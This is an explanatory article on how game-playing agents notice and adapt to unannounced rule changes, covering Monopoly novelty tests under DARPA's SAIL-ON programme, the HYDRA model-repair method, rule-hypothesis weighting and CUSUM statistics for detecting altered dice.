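# How game-playing agents detect and adapt to changed rules

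## What is a rule change in a game, and what must the agent do about it?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. The famous agents for chess and Go learned under rules that never changed, and most agents rely on one fixed version of their game's rules, either programmed in or learned in training. When a rent, a fine or the number of dice changes partway through a series of games, such an agent keeps playing as if the old rules applied. Researchers study how an agent can notice the change, work out what it is, and play well again without anyone rebuilding it.

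Much of that research uses the property-trading board game Monopoly, where one small change to the board shows the difficulty. On the US board, the two most expensive properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, are the only blue ones, and a player must own both before building a house on either. In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) imagine Boardwalk turning lime green, a colour that no other square has. Boardwalk is then its own colour group, so whoever owns it can build at once, and the same holds for Park Place, now the only blue property. An agent that still uses the old colours will not build on Boardwalk if it owns that property alone, and will overpay for Park Place to complete a pair that no longer exists.

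The agent has three jobs here. *Detection* means deciding that something has changed. *Characterisation* means working out what changed, which in this case is Boardwalk's colour and therefore the size of its group, now one instead of two. *Adaptation* (many papers write "accommodation") means changing how the agent plays, here by building on Boardwalk straight away and bidding more for it.

An agent that detects a change may still fail to adapt to it. For example, it can read a square's new colour off the board and still value the square by what it learned under the old one. An agent can also adapt without detecting anything. A program that recounts the colour groups before every decision will build on Boardwalk correctly without ever reporting a change. Some changes require no adaptation. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if Boardwalk and Park Place both turned lime green, an agent could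 carry on as before, as long as the unfamiliar colour did not crash it. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) use the term "nuisance novelty" in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* for a change that is real but makes little difference to the agent.

A *novelty* is a lasting change to a game's rules, objects, payoffs or probabilities that nobody has told the agent about. A run of bad rolls or one strange trade by an opponent is not a novelty, because the ordinary game allows both. Such events are a large part of why novelties are hard to detect in a game with dice.

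### The rules of Monopoly

In Monopoly, players take turns rolling two dice and moving a token around a loop of 40 squares. Twenty-eight of the squares are properties: 22 streets in eight colour groups, four railroads and two utilities. Under the publisher Hasbro's printed rules, a player who lands on an unowned property may buy it at the price on the board. If the player declines, the bank auctions it. A player who lands on someone else's property pays rent.

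Rent depends heavily on the colour groups. Illinois Avenue earns its owner $20 a visit, $40 once the owner holds the whole group, $100 with one house on it and $1,100 with a hotel. The owner must build houses evenly across the group, up to four per street, and can then buy a hotel. The bank buys buildings back at half price. An owner short of cash can also mortgage a property to the bank, but collects no rent on it until the loan is repaid plus 10%.

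Players collect $200 each time they pass the starting square, Go. A player in jail can get out by paying a $50 fine, rolling a double, or using a card. Cards from two 16-card decks, Chance and Community Chest, bring further gains and losses. Players who cannot pay what they owe go bankrupt and leave the game, and the last one left wins.

Nearly every figure in those rules is an *attribute*, a numerical or categorical fact about the game that someone could change without changing anything else. The prices, the fine, the 10%, the colours and the number of dice are all attributes.

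### The closed-world assumption and SAIL-ON

Designers of game-playing programs have mostly been able to treat such facts as permanent. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a "closed world" as one in which the kinds of things, their properties, the available actions and the way the game unfolds are all fixed, and usually known to the agent before it starts. A chess program in a closed world may face a bishop move it has never seen, but its rules already cover how bishops move. They would not cover a new piece with its own movement rule. A designer who assumes a closed world can work out dice odds, or train a network on millions of games, just once.

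DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set out to break the assumption with a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Announcing it in February 2019, DARPA (2019) argued that systems which master chess and Go cope badly with the shifting conditions that troops face. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed in March and reviewed earlier methods. Expert systems, which run on hand-written rules, were brittle and expensive to keep up to date as the world changed. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, generated enormous amounts of training data under rules that never varied. Self-driving cars dealt with new situations by retraining on many more miles of driving.

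The call defined novel situations as ones that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. By this definition, the same change can be novel to one agent but not to another, because agents can make different assumptions. The definition is very broad, as Kejriwal and Thomas concede, and the programme needed narrower categories before anyone could run a test.

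DARPA also objected that the researchers who built a solution usually invented the novelties it had to handle. Under SAIL-ON, therefore, some teams would build a test environment and a generator of novelties for it, while others would build agents. No team could do both, according to a 2021 article in The Conversation by GNOME's lead author. A government team would check the results and apply the agents to a military problem. The plan had three phases over 42 months. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) says work began in November 2019 and was due to continue until 2023. DARPA now lists the programme as complete.

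### GNOME

The Monopoly environment came from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Its simulator is called GNOME, short for Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments. The paper by Kejriwal and Thomas did not appear online until 2025, but it describes the set-up of about 2020, when Thomas and Kejriwal (2020) demonstrated the simulator at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

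GNOME runs a four-player game. An outside team's agent connects through a programming interface and plays against three agents that follow hand-written strategies and do not adapt. The novelty generator is a separate program. The institute published an example generator so that teams could practise, but kept the one used in the evaluations secret.

Visitors to the demonstration could choose among a few novelties. One raised the number of dice from two to three, four or five. A player on Park Place needs a two to reach Boardwalk on the next roll, which is impossible with three or more dice. Players are therefore less likely to land twice in a row on a colour group whose streets are close together, while owning all four railroads still pays well. Another novelty gave every street the same colour except for those in one small group. This left two colour groups, one of them huge, so the sensible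 plan was to collect railroads or complete the small group. The demonstration agents could not adapt, and often two of them each held half of the small group and refused to sell. Since every player kept collecting $200 at Go, some of those games never ended.

A third option, "swap and extend", stretched a square over several neighbouring positions. If the tax squares grow to five positions each, a player can pay tax several times in a single circuit and should keep cash in hand. If a street grows instead, its expected rent multiplies, and it is worth buying even at a steep premium. The article in The Conversation also describes a version in which players pay a wealth tax when they pass Go, and Baker mentions one in which they may build houses without owning the whole group.

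### Kinds of novelty

Early published tests used class, attribute and representation novelties, and later ones used action, interaction and relation novelties. The first three examples in the table come from *An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022), and the rest come from their 2023 paper.

| Kind | What changes | Example in Monopoly |
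|---|---|---|
| Class | A new kind of object, or a new feature of existing ones | Winning an auction now costs a tax on top of the bid |
| Attribute | The value of something that already exists | The jail fine rises from $50 to $200 |
| Representation | The layout or description of the board | Squares swap places, and some stretch over several positions |
| Action | What a player can do, or what follows from doing it | A player may stay in jail at will, but then pays the bank a fee whenever rent comes in |
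| Interaction | How players deal with one another | One player may ask another for a loan and repay it over an agreed time |
| Relation | A fixed tie between several things | In one colour group, a player must improve every property in the same move or lose the improvement |

The SAIL-ON teams jointly drew up a longer list that connects the two schemes. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) gives its eight levels as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The definition of each level refers to new "classes, attributes, or representations" of the thing in question. So "attribute" describes how something is new, while "action" describes what is new. Chadwick and colleagues assign objects to the programme's first phase, and actions, relations and interactions to its second, which explains why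 the papers switch vocabulary.

Researchers sometimes classify similar changes differently. Kejriwal and Thomas treat the recolouring of Boardwalk as an attribute novelty. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, whose agent took part in the evaluations, list changes to the colour sets under representation in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021). A score for "attribute novelties" therefore depends partly on how the evaluators classified each change, and they kept the list secret.

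Evaluators also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, but the papers again define these terms differently. Doctor and colleagues base the grades on how hard it is to adapt. Thai and colleagues (2023) also consider how hard the novelty is to detect. In their grading, an easy new action is available to the agent from the start, a medium one becomes visible when other players use it, and a hard one works only in special circumstances that the agent may have to seek out.

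### How a trial runs

A *trial*, which some papers call a tournament, is a run of games, often 100. The first games follow the standard rules. At the *change point*, which the agent's developers do not know, the evaluators introduce a single novelty that stays in force for the rest of the trial. Kejriwal and Thomas describe, for example, a 40-game trial where the novelty begins in game 10. Because luck matters so much in Monopoly, the evaluators run several trials for each novelty.

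The agent may carry what it learns from one game to the next, but it may not go offline to retrain. It therefore cannot practise the new game thousands of times, as a trained network usually would. It has to adapt within a few real games, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report a limit of three hours per game.

A novelty that stays in force can still vary from game to game. The evaluators can draw it afresh for each game from a fixed distribution, for example by picking three, four or five dice at random. An agent that sees four dice in one game and assumes there will always be four will be wrong in many of the games that follow.

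An odd label or a new field in the software's data can reveal a rule change, so Kejriwal and Thomas say that teams must act in good faith and rely only on what a player could observe. They also run each agent before the formal test to check that it does not crash, since a crash would not show how well the agent handles novelty.

### The scores

When an agent is confident that the game has changed, it sends a yes-or-no signal. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define *novelty detection accuracy* as the percentage of trials in which the agent reported the novelty and raised no false alarm before the novelty appeared. Thai and colleagues, in their two papers, call this measure the percentage of correctly detected trials.

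Under this measure, an agent that raises a single early false alarm gets no credit for the trial, even if it later detects the real change. A low score can therefore mean that the agent misses changes or that it often reports changes that have not happened, and only a separate count of false alarms, which the 2023 paper includes, can distinguish the two. The measure is lenient in other respects. It does not account for *detection delay*, the number of games between the change and the alarm, or require the agent to characterise the change. Since every trial contains a novelty, an agent that always signalled in game 60, regardless of what it had observed, would get full credit for any trial in which the change had already happened.

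*Novelty reaction performance* is meant to capture adaptation, but papers define it differently. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues divide the agent's win rate after the novelty by a baseline agent's win rate before it. The formula in Thai and colleagues' 2022 paper instead divides by the agent's own win rate before the novelty, and their 2023 formula divides by a fixed baseline of 65%. An agent that wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 60% after scores 75% by the 2022 formula and 92% by the 2023 one.

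The 2022 paper seems to apply its own formula inconsistently. For attribute novelties in the outside evaluation, it reports a win rate of 75.47% and a reaction score of 113.44%. Dividing that win rate by the agent's earlier 76.48% would give a score of about 99%, so the evaluators must have used a lower baseline, near the 65% in the later paper.

The choice of baseline can make a decline look like a gain. If a strong player slips from 80% to 72%, it scores 111% against a fixed 65% baseline but 90% against its own past record. Even the second score can't distinguish good adaptation from a novelty that happens to make the game easier. A better test compares the agent with a copy of itself that plays the same changed games with adaptation switched off. Thai and colleagues ran that experiment for both papers.

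## How does an agent find out which rule has changed?

An agent can discover some rule changes by reading the game state, but others only by seeing the results of moves. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed their Monopoly agent around this difference. The agent keeps an expected value for attributes such as rents and dice odds. For *tracked attributes*, the simulator supplies the current values with the game state, so the agent can compare them directly with its own. The agent has to work out the values of *inferred attributes* from the results of actions and dice rolls, because the simulator does not supply them.

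The rate at which the bank buys back a property is an inferred attribute. The bank normally pays half of the property's value, but Thai and colleagues raised this to 75% for a test in their 2022 paper. Nothing on the board shows the change, so an agent has no evidence of it before the first sale. An agent that sells a $200 railroad gets $150 instead of the $100 it expected, and can divide 150 by 200 to find the new rate.

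Changes to an action's effect tend to take longer to detect. In the team's tests, the 2022 agent reported new entities, such as a rearranged board, after an average of 0.13 games, but needed 2.6 games to report that an action had a new effect. The agent can't detect the change if nobody takes that action. Dice add to the delay, because one roll is rarely enough to show that the odds have changed.

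### Comparing the expected state with the observed one

The agent in the 2023 paper by Thai and colleagues predicts what each move will do, so that it can catch changes it cannot see on the board. It has a *knowledge base*, a written description of the game that lists every action with its effects and its *preconditions*, which must be true before a player can take the action. To pay the jail fine, for example, a player must be in jail and have enough cash. The effects are that the player leaves jail and has less money.

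The agent predicts the next state from the last known state and the action taken. The simulator then sends the actual state and the actions that players have taken since the agent last moved. If the two states differ, or if an action does not fit its description, the agent concludes that the game may have changed. The table gives an example of each mismatch that the 2022 and 2023 papers describe.

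| Mismatch | Example in Monopoly |
|---|---|
| Somebody takes an action that is not in the knowledge base | One player asks another for a loan |
| An action fails although its preconditions hold | A player owns all the orange streets but cannot build on them |
| An action succeeds although a precondition does not hold | A player builds on a street without owning the whole colour group |
| An action has an unexpected effect | The winner of an auction pays more than the bid |
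| The state changes unexpectedly although nobody has acted | A player passes Go and receives something other than $200 |

The accuracy of this check depends on the knowledge base. Monopoly's bank has a limited stock of houses, so a player who owns all the orange streets may be unable to build because the bank has run out. If the designers forgot to list the precondition that the bank must have houses left, the agent would report a novelty even though no rule had changed.

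A mismatch also gives the agent only a rough idea of what has changed. When a player cannot build on an orange street, the new rule might ban building on that street, on the whole orange group or on every group. When a player has an unexpected amount of cash, the agent still needs to find the new price or fine.

### Working backwards to the new value

Thai and colleagues find the new value with *answer set programming*, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. A program called a solver then looks for every set of conclusions that is consistent with all the facts and rules. Each such set is an *answer set*, and there may be one, several or none.

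Thai and colleagues illustrate the method with a player who has $500 and pays to leave jail:

1. The knowledge base contains the fact that the fine is $50. The solver finds one answer set, in which the player has $450 after paying.
2. The simulator reports that the player actually has $477, so something has changed.
3. The agent deletes the fact that the fine is $50. In its place it puts a "choice rule", which allows the fine to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 500. There are now 500 answer sets, one for each possible fine.
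4. The agent adds a constraint that removes every answer set in which the predicted cash differs from the observed $477. Only a fine of $23 survives, because 500 − 23 = 477.

The agent then stores $23 as the fine and uses it in later predictions.

The paper's explanation of this example mistakenly gives the predicted cash as $500, which is what the player had before paying. The answer set printed just above it correctly has $450. A more serious mistake is that the printed rule for paying the fine always subtracts 50, when it should subtract the current value of the fine. As printed, the rule would give $450 for all 500 candidates, so the constraint would remove every one of them and the solver would find no answer. More generally, an agent can only work out a new value for something that its designers wrote as a variable.

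Answer set programming is useful here because the same rules can calculate the player's cash from the fine, as an ordinary simulator does, or the fine from the cash, as the agent needs to. To switch from the first calculation to the second, the designers replace a fact with a choice rule and add a constraint. Thai and colleagues note that any language would do for the comparison in step 2, and they also wrote that part in Python.

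Answer set programming is slow here because two unknown amounts with 500 possible values each already give 250,000 combinations, and a game of Monopoly can go on indefinitely. For the outside evaluation, the team therefore replaced it with Python code that used the game simulator.

The extended abstract by Thai and colleagues describes the answer set method and then reports the outside scores, but doesn't mention that the tested agent used Python instead. The scores are therefore evidence for the general approach of comparing expected and observed states, but not for answer set programming in particular. They also don't show how often the agent worked out the correct new value.

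### When several explanations fit

The jail fine is an easy case because only one number can explain the result, but mortgages are harder. A player who has mortgaged Kentucky Avenue normally pays $121 to redeem it, which is the $110 mortgage value plus 10% interest. If the bank charges $132 instead, the interest rate may have risen to 20% (110 × 1.2 = 132), or the mortgage value may have risen to $120 (120 × 1.1 = 132).

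The agent can tell these explanations apart by making a suitable second transaction. The table adds two more explanations for the $132 charge and shows what each would mean for other transactions. Boardwalk's mortgage value is normally $200.

| Explanation | Cost of redeeming Kentucky Avenue | Cost of redeeming Boardwalk | Cash received for mortgaging Kentucky Avenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $121 | $220 | $110 |
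| Interest is now 20% | $132 | $240 | $110 |
| Kentucky Avenue's mortgage value is now $120 | $132 | $220 | $120 |
| Every mortgage value has risen by one-eleventh | $132 | $240 | $120 |
| The bank adds a flat fee of $11 | $132 | $231 | $110 |

If redeeming Boardwalk costs $220, only Kentucky Avenue's mortgage value has changed. If it costs $240, the agent still can't tell whether the interest rate or mortgage values in general have risen. To find out, it would have to see how much the bank pays out for a mortgage, which it may already know if it mortgaged Kentucky Avenue earlier in the same game. If the simulator lists mortgage values in the game state, the agent can check them immediately. Tracked attributes can therefore help show what has happened to inferred ones.

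The method in Thai and colleagues' 2022 paper only partly addresses this problem. The agent has a separate module for each kind of change, such as one for the jail fine and another for the cost of freeing a mortgaged property. Each module varies one attribute and leaves everything else at its old value. If only one answer set remains and its value is new, the agent concludes that it has identified the novelty.

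With the $132 charge, however, a module for interest rates would find only one answer, 20%, and a module for mortgage values would find only $120, because neither tests whether the other rule has changed. To avoid settling on the wrong explanation, the agent would have to compare results across modules and keep both explanations until a later transaction ruled one out.

### Hidden moves, multiple changes and new strategies

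The agent also has to explain results without seeing everything that led to them. The 2023 paper notes that an agent in this version of Monopoly cannot monitor all of the other players' actions and interactions. Suppose an opponent has $600 when the agent's turn ends and $450 when the agent's next turn begins. If the agent knows only that the opponent paid a rent that used to be $100, it cannot tell where the other $50 went. The rent may have gone up, the bank may have introduced a fee, or the opponent may have paid somebody $50 in a trade. The agent's own transactions are better evidence because it knows what it did.

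Identifying a changed rule is harder when several rules change at once. If both the interest rate and the mortgage value can change, a $132 charge also fits a $100 mortgage at 32% interest, along with many other pairs. Thai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their agent cannot explicitly handle several novelties at once and may be unable to tell which one caused a mismatch, a problem that trials with a single novelty avoid.

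Opponents can also change how they play while the rules stay the same. An agent that checks moves against the rules will not flag an odd move if it is legal, but one that treats other players' habits as evidence about the rules can mistake a new strategy for a new rule. If opponents stop building on orange streets, for instance, there may be a new ban, or they may prefer to save their money. A failed attempt to build would be much stronger evidence of a ban than the absence of attempts.

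Thai and colleagues list this as a limitation of the 2023 agent, which has no model of its opponents' strategies. They suggest learning how likely each opponent is to take each action in a given state, so that the agent could notice a shift in behaviour. The problem is smaller against GNOME's unchanging opponents than it would be against people.

### Repairing the model

Thai and colleagues look for a value that reproduces the observed state exactly. That works for Monopoly, where cash comes in whole dollars, but not for games that simulate physics, where measurements are noisy and predictions are never quite right. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that tolerates small errors. The researchers tested their system, HYDRA, which also came out of SAIL-ON, on a version of Angry Birds,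 a crafting task in Minecraft, and CartPole++, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it.

HYDRA plans its moves using a *world model*, which here is a written description of how the game's state changes. After carrying out a plan, it simulates the same plan in the model and measures how far the predicted states were from the observed ones. The result is an inconsistency score:

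C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × dᵢ

Here n is the length of the observed sequence, dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and observed states at step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because γⁱ shrinks as i grows, later steps count for less. This discount keeps small errors that build up over a plan from dominating the score.

If the score is above a threshold, HYDRA searches for a change to the model that lowers the score. The designers list the quantities it may alter and set a fixed step for each. In CartPole++, for example, it can change the cart's mass or gravity in steps of 1, and the pole's length in steps of 0.1. HYDRA first tries single steps, rerunning the plan in each altered model, and then adds further steps to the most promising candidates. It chooses between candidates using both the inconsistency score and the number of steps, so it favours small repairs. It stops when the score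 falls below the threshold.

In one experiment, the researchers increased the cart's mass from 1 to 10. HYDRA found a repair that added 9 to the mass and changed nothing else, which reduced the score to 0.0068, below the threshold of 0.009. The full search took 19 seconds. A faster version, which changes only one quantity per repair, took 1.34 seconds on average.

Repairs based on a single attempt at the task were sometimes wrong. When the researchers made every push four times as strong, HYDRA sometimes chose a wrong repair at first and corrected it after further attempts. When they doubled the force from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA settled on either 20 or 21, because both were close enough.

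Because of the threshold, HYDRA can also leave a real change unrepaired. When the researchers raised gravity from 9.81 to 20 metres per second squared, the agent kept playing well and attempted no repair. This is reasonable if the goal is to keep playing well, but would be a failure if the goal were to report every change. The exact comparison used in Monopoly would detect even a $1 increase in the jail fine once a player paid it.

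HYDRA prefers small repairs, which lets it choose between explanations, but the choice depends on the step sizes. Suppose a designer applied the method to the $132 charge and set steps of $10 for mortgage values and one percentage point for interest. Raising the mortgage value to $120 would take one step and raising interest to 20% would take ten, so the search would favour the mortgage value. If the interest steps were ten percentage points instead, the two explanations would tie, even though the game was the same.

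The faster version also assumes that a novelty has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues defend this with an argument from fault diagnosis. If two parts of a machine fail independently, each 1% of the time, both will have failed only 0.01% of the time. The argument is weaker for game rules, because people change them on purpose. A new edition might well raise prices and rents together. The assumption was safe in the researchers' experiments because they introduced only one novelty per trial.

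HYDRA's main limitation is that it can alter only the numbers on its list. It could find a new rent or fine, but not a ban on building on orange streets, because that would require a new precondition. Mohan and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The designers also have to choose the steps and the threshold by hand.

Planning researchers call this general approach *model repair*. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) points out that the name presupposes the existing model is wrong. But in a game with hidden moves, the model may be correct even when the agent's predictions fail, for example because it missed a trade. A "repair" would then introduce an error.

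### Keeping more than one explanation

In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) set out to build a system that recognises an important change as soon as it occurs and characterises it from only a few observations. This is difficult because more explanations fit a smaller set of observations.

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) ask language models to propose repairs, which they define as sets of small edits to a description of the available actions. They judge each repair against plans that should work and plans that should not. Both kinds of evidence are necessary because an agent that considered only successful moves could not rule out a model that allowed every move. In Monopoly, the agent learns of the ban on building on orange streets when its attempt to build on one is refused.

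A repaired rule can fit all the evidence and still be wrong. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) simulated 24 devices with two stages each. Each stage had a hidden rule that determined which combinations of four on-off settings it would accept. The agent began with an incorrect version of each rule and six observations. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then proposed a corrected rule that fitted all six observations, but it recovered the true rule in only 16 of 48 cases.

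Hwang and Won therefore had the agent keep and weight every rule that fitted the observations. A new observation eliminates the rules that contradict it, much as the constraint did in the jail-fine example. The agent uses the remaining rules to estimate how likely each course of action is to succeed, and picks the one with the lowest expected cost. It can also choose a backup that always works but has a high cost.

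This agent doesn't need to identify the correct rule before it acts if the same action is best under every remaining explanation. Similarly, an agent charged $132 to redeem Kentucky Avenue can ignore the question of interest rates if it is only deciding whether to redeem that property again at the same price, but not if it is about to redeem Boardwalk.

The researchers compared two agents on separate tasks, each starting from the same six observations. One agent relied entirely on the language model's rule, while the other gave that rule half the weight and spread the rest evenly over all the rules that fitted. The second agent's total cost was 2.1% lower, but its costs fell on only eight devices, rose on nine and stayed the same on seven.

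When the agent instead did 64 jobs in a row on each device and learned from the outcomes, it did better by weighting all the fitting rules equally from the start. This cost about 6% less than giving the language model's rule half the weight. The extra weight made the agent choose the backup on 741 jobs instead of 571, and each time it lost a chance to see whether the device would accept its settings. The agent ruled out 30 of the language model's 32 incorrect rules during its ordinary work when it used equal weights, but only 16 when it favoured the language model's rule.

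## How does an agent tell a changed die from a run of luck?

An agent can detect a changed jail fine by comparing expected and observed states, because the old rule predicts one exact amount. The old rule for a die predicts only that each face will come up about a sixth of the time in the long run. Even three sixes in a row are consistent with both a fair die and a loaded one, so an agent can't treat one surprising roll as proof that the die has changed.

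### Changes that one roll can prove

An agent can detect some changes to the dice without statistics. The dice must have changed if three land where there used to be two, or if a die that used to have six faces shows a seven. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' 2021 Monopoly agent detects added dice, missing dice and extra sides directly from the rolls.

An agent may still wait a while to see a seven, which would prove that the die has changed. If the die has seven equally likely faces, the first seven takes 7 rolls on average, but the chance of seeing none in 20 rolls is (6/7)²⁰, or about 4.6%. The wait would be much longer if the agent saw only the total of two dice. With one seven-faced die and one ordinary die, the only total that two ordinary dice couldn't produce is 13, which needs a seven and a six together and comes up once in 42 throws on average.

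Removing a face from a die is harder to detect than adding one, because a die that can no longer show a six produces only results that an ordinary die could also produce. A fair die would go twenty-five rolls without a six about 1% of the time, so such a run strongly suggests a changed die but doesn't prove it. A loaded die is similarly hard to detect, because it changes how often each face appears without producing any impossible results.

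An agent can easily overrate hints like these. Suppose a die shows 20 sixes in 60 rolls, when 10 would be normal. A fair die does this about once in 800 sets of 60 rolls. But an agent that watches 6,000 rolls sees 100 separate blocks of 60, and 20 ones or 20 fours would look just as suspicious. A fair die has about a one-in-two chance of producing at least one such block. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, point out that the guarantee of the chi-squared test, the usual check on whether counts fit their expected proportions, holds only for a single test. An agent in a game needs to check after every roll.

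### Adding up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page published a method for continuous checking in 1954 called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It compares the old die with one specific new die. For each roll, the agent divides the probability of the result under the new odds by its probability under the old odds, and takes the natural logarithm. This number, the *log-likelihood ratio*, is positive if the result is more likely with the new die and negative if it is more likely with the old one.

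Suppose the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and each of the other faces falls to 2/15. A six is now twice as likely as before, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. Any other face is 0.8 times as likely as before, so it subtracts 0.223. The agent keeps a running score W, which it never allows to fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

Here Zₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of roll n. The score starts at zero, and the rolls six, six, three, five and six take it to 0.693, 1.386, 1.163, 0.940 and 1.633. The agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

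The method works because the score tends to fall before the change and rise after it, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. While the die is fair, a roll lowers the sum by 0.070 on average, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the change, a roll raises the sum by 0.082 on average. This figure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new odds and the old, which measures the average evidence from a roll.

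The reset at zero prevents old rolls from hiding new ones. Without it, the sum would fall to about −70 after 1,000 fair rolls, and would take roughly 850 rolls of the loaded die to get back to zero.

An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each observation separately. That can work for a factory measurement that suddenly goes far out of range, but not for this die. The most suspicious single result is a six, so the chart would have to raise an alarm at every six or never raise one.

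With a threshold of 6.9, the CUSUM agent needs about 6.9 / 0.082 = 84 rolls to detect the change. In a four-player game, where each die is rolled about four times a round, that is 21 rounds. At this threshold, false alarms are on average at least about 1,000 rolls apart, because e^6.9 is roughly 1,000.

A bet shows where this guarantee comes from. A gambler stakes $1 on the first roll and bets the whole balance on each later roll. A six doubles the balance, and any other face multiplies it by 0.8. If the die is fair, the expected balance stays the same after each roll, since (1/6 × 2) + (5/6 × 0.8) = 1. The chance that $1 ever grows to $1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new $1 bet at every roll and raising the alarm when any of them reaches a set target, such as $1,000. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, states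 his theorem that if one test has a false-alarm probability of at most α, restarting it at every observation gives a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/α.

Both figures are conservative for this die. A closer calculation, which allows for the resets and the final jump past the threshold, gives a mean delay of about 76 rolls and about 20,000 rolls between false alarms. A designer willing to accept a false alarm every 1,000 rolls could lower the threshold to around 4 and detect the change in about 40 rolls.

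### The trade between delay and false alarms

Lowering the threshold always makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

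Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, stated this trade-off precisely. He looked for the detection rule with the shortest worst-case delay among all those whose mean time to a false alarm is at least γ. The worst case covers every possible moment for the change and every possible sequence of observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when the score is at zero as the die changes.

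Lorden proved that as γ grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.082. He also proved that CUSUM achieves this limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result. If the designer sets the threshold so that the mean time to a false alarm is exactly γ, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every γ, not just for very large ones. Both results assume independent observations and known odds before and after the change.

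Lorden's formula is too rough to give the exact delay when γ is only 1,000, as the figure of 40 rolls shows. It is more useful for showing how the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds ln 10 / 0.082, or about 28 rolls, whether the starting rate is one per 1,000 rolls or one per million.

Accepting a slightly longer detection delay to reduce false alarms makes sense under the SAIL-ON scoring, where one early false alarm loses all credit for detection in a trial. Suppose a game takes 200 rolls of a die, and the change comes after ten games. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so an agent with a mean of 1,000 rolls between false alarms has an 86% chance of at least one in the 2,000 rolls before the change. Raising the mean to 200,000 rolls cuts that chance to 1% and adds only about 64 rolls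 to the delay.

The size of the change matters far more than the threshold. The table shows four changes, all with a threshold of 6.9. In each case, the agent tests for the change that occurred.

| Change to one die | Effect of each roll on the score | Approximate rolls until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A seventh face, with all seven equally likely | A seven is proof; any other face subtracts 0.154 | 7 |
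| No sixes, with the other five faces equally likely | Any face except six adds 0.182; a six returns the score to zero | 38 |
| Probability of a six rises to 1/3 | A six adds 0.693; any other face subtracts 0.223 | 84 |
| Probability of a six rises to 1/5 | A six adds 0.182; any other face subtracts 0.041 | 1,800 |

The increase in the probability of a six is one-fifth as large in the last row as in the row above, but it takes more than 20 times as long to detect. For small biases, the evidence from each roll is roughly proportional to the square of the bias. An agent may therefore play several whole games with a slightly loaded die before it has good reason to suspect the die has changed.

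### When the new odds are unknown

A real agent would do worse than the table suggests, because it doesn't know which face is loaded or by how much. One solution is the *generalised likelihood ratio*. After every roll, the agent considers every possible starting point for the change and, for each one, finds the new odds that best fit the rolls since then. It raises an alarm if the best combination scores above the threshold.

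For a die, the best-fitting odds are simply the observed frequencies. If face i has come up cᵢ times in the last n rolls, the score for that stretch is

Σ cᵢ × ln(6cᵢ / n)

The 60 rolls with 20 sixes and eight of every other face score 4.94. But short stretches score too high. Any single roll scores ln 6, or 1.79, because the best-fitting die always lands on that face. Four identical rolls in a row score 7.17, enough to cross the threshold of 6.9. A fair die produces such a run every 259 rolls on average, so the guarantee of 1,000 rolls no longer holds.

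The designer can raise the threshold to compensate. Lorden showed how to do this for a broad family of distributions with one unknown number, without increasing the limiting delay, although *Beyond boundaries* describes his bound on false alarms as usually too pessimistic. The generalised version also takes more computation, because it generally has to go back over the past data, while CUSUM needs to store only one number. An agent can save work by looking only at a recent window, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which the agent doesn't know.

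The other common solution is to average over the possible new odds instead of picking the best. Lindon and Malek give a test of this kind for counts that fall into several categories. They wrote it for online experiments, for example to check whether software is assigning visitors to different versions of a page in the intended proportions, but the mathematics applies equally to a die. The agent starts with odds of 1 between "loaded" and "fair". After each roll, it multiplies the odds by

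[(aᵢ + cᵢ) / (A + n)] ÷ (1/6)

where cᵢ is how often the face that has just come up had appeared in the previous n rolls. The aᵢ are imaginary earlier rolls of each face, and A is their total. The fraction in square brackets is the prediction of an agent that learns the odds as it goes, so the "loaded" explanation gains only when past rolls help to predict the next one.

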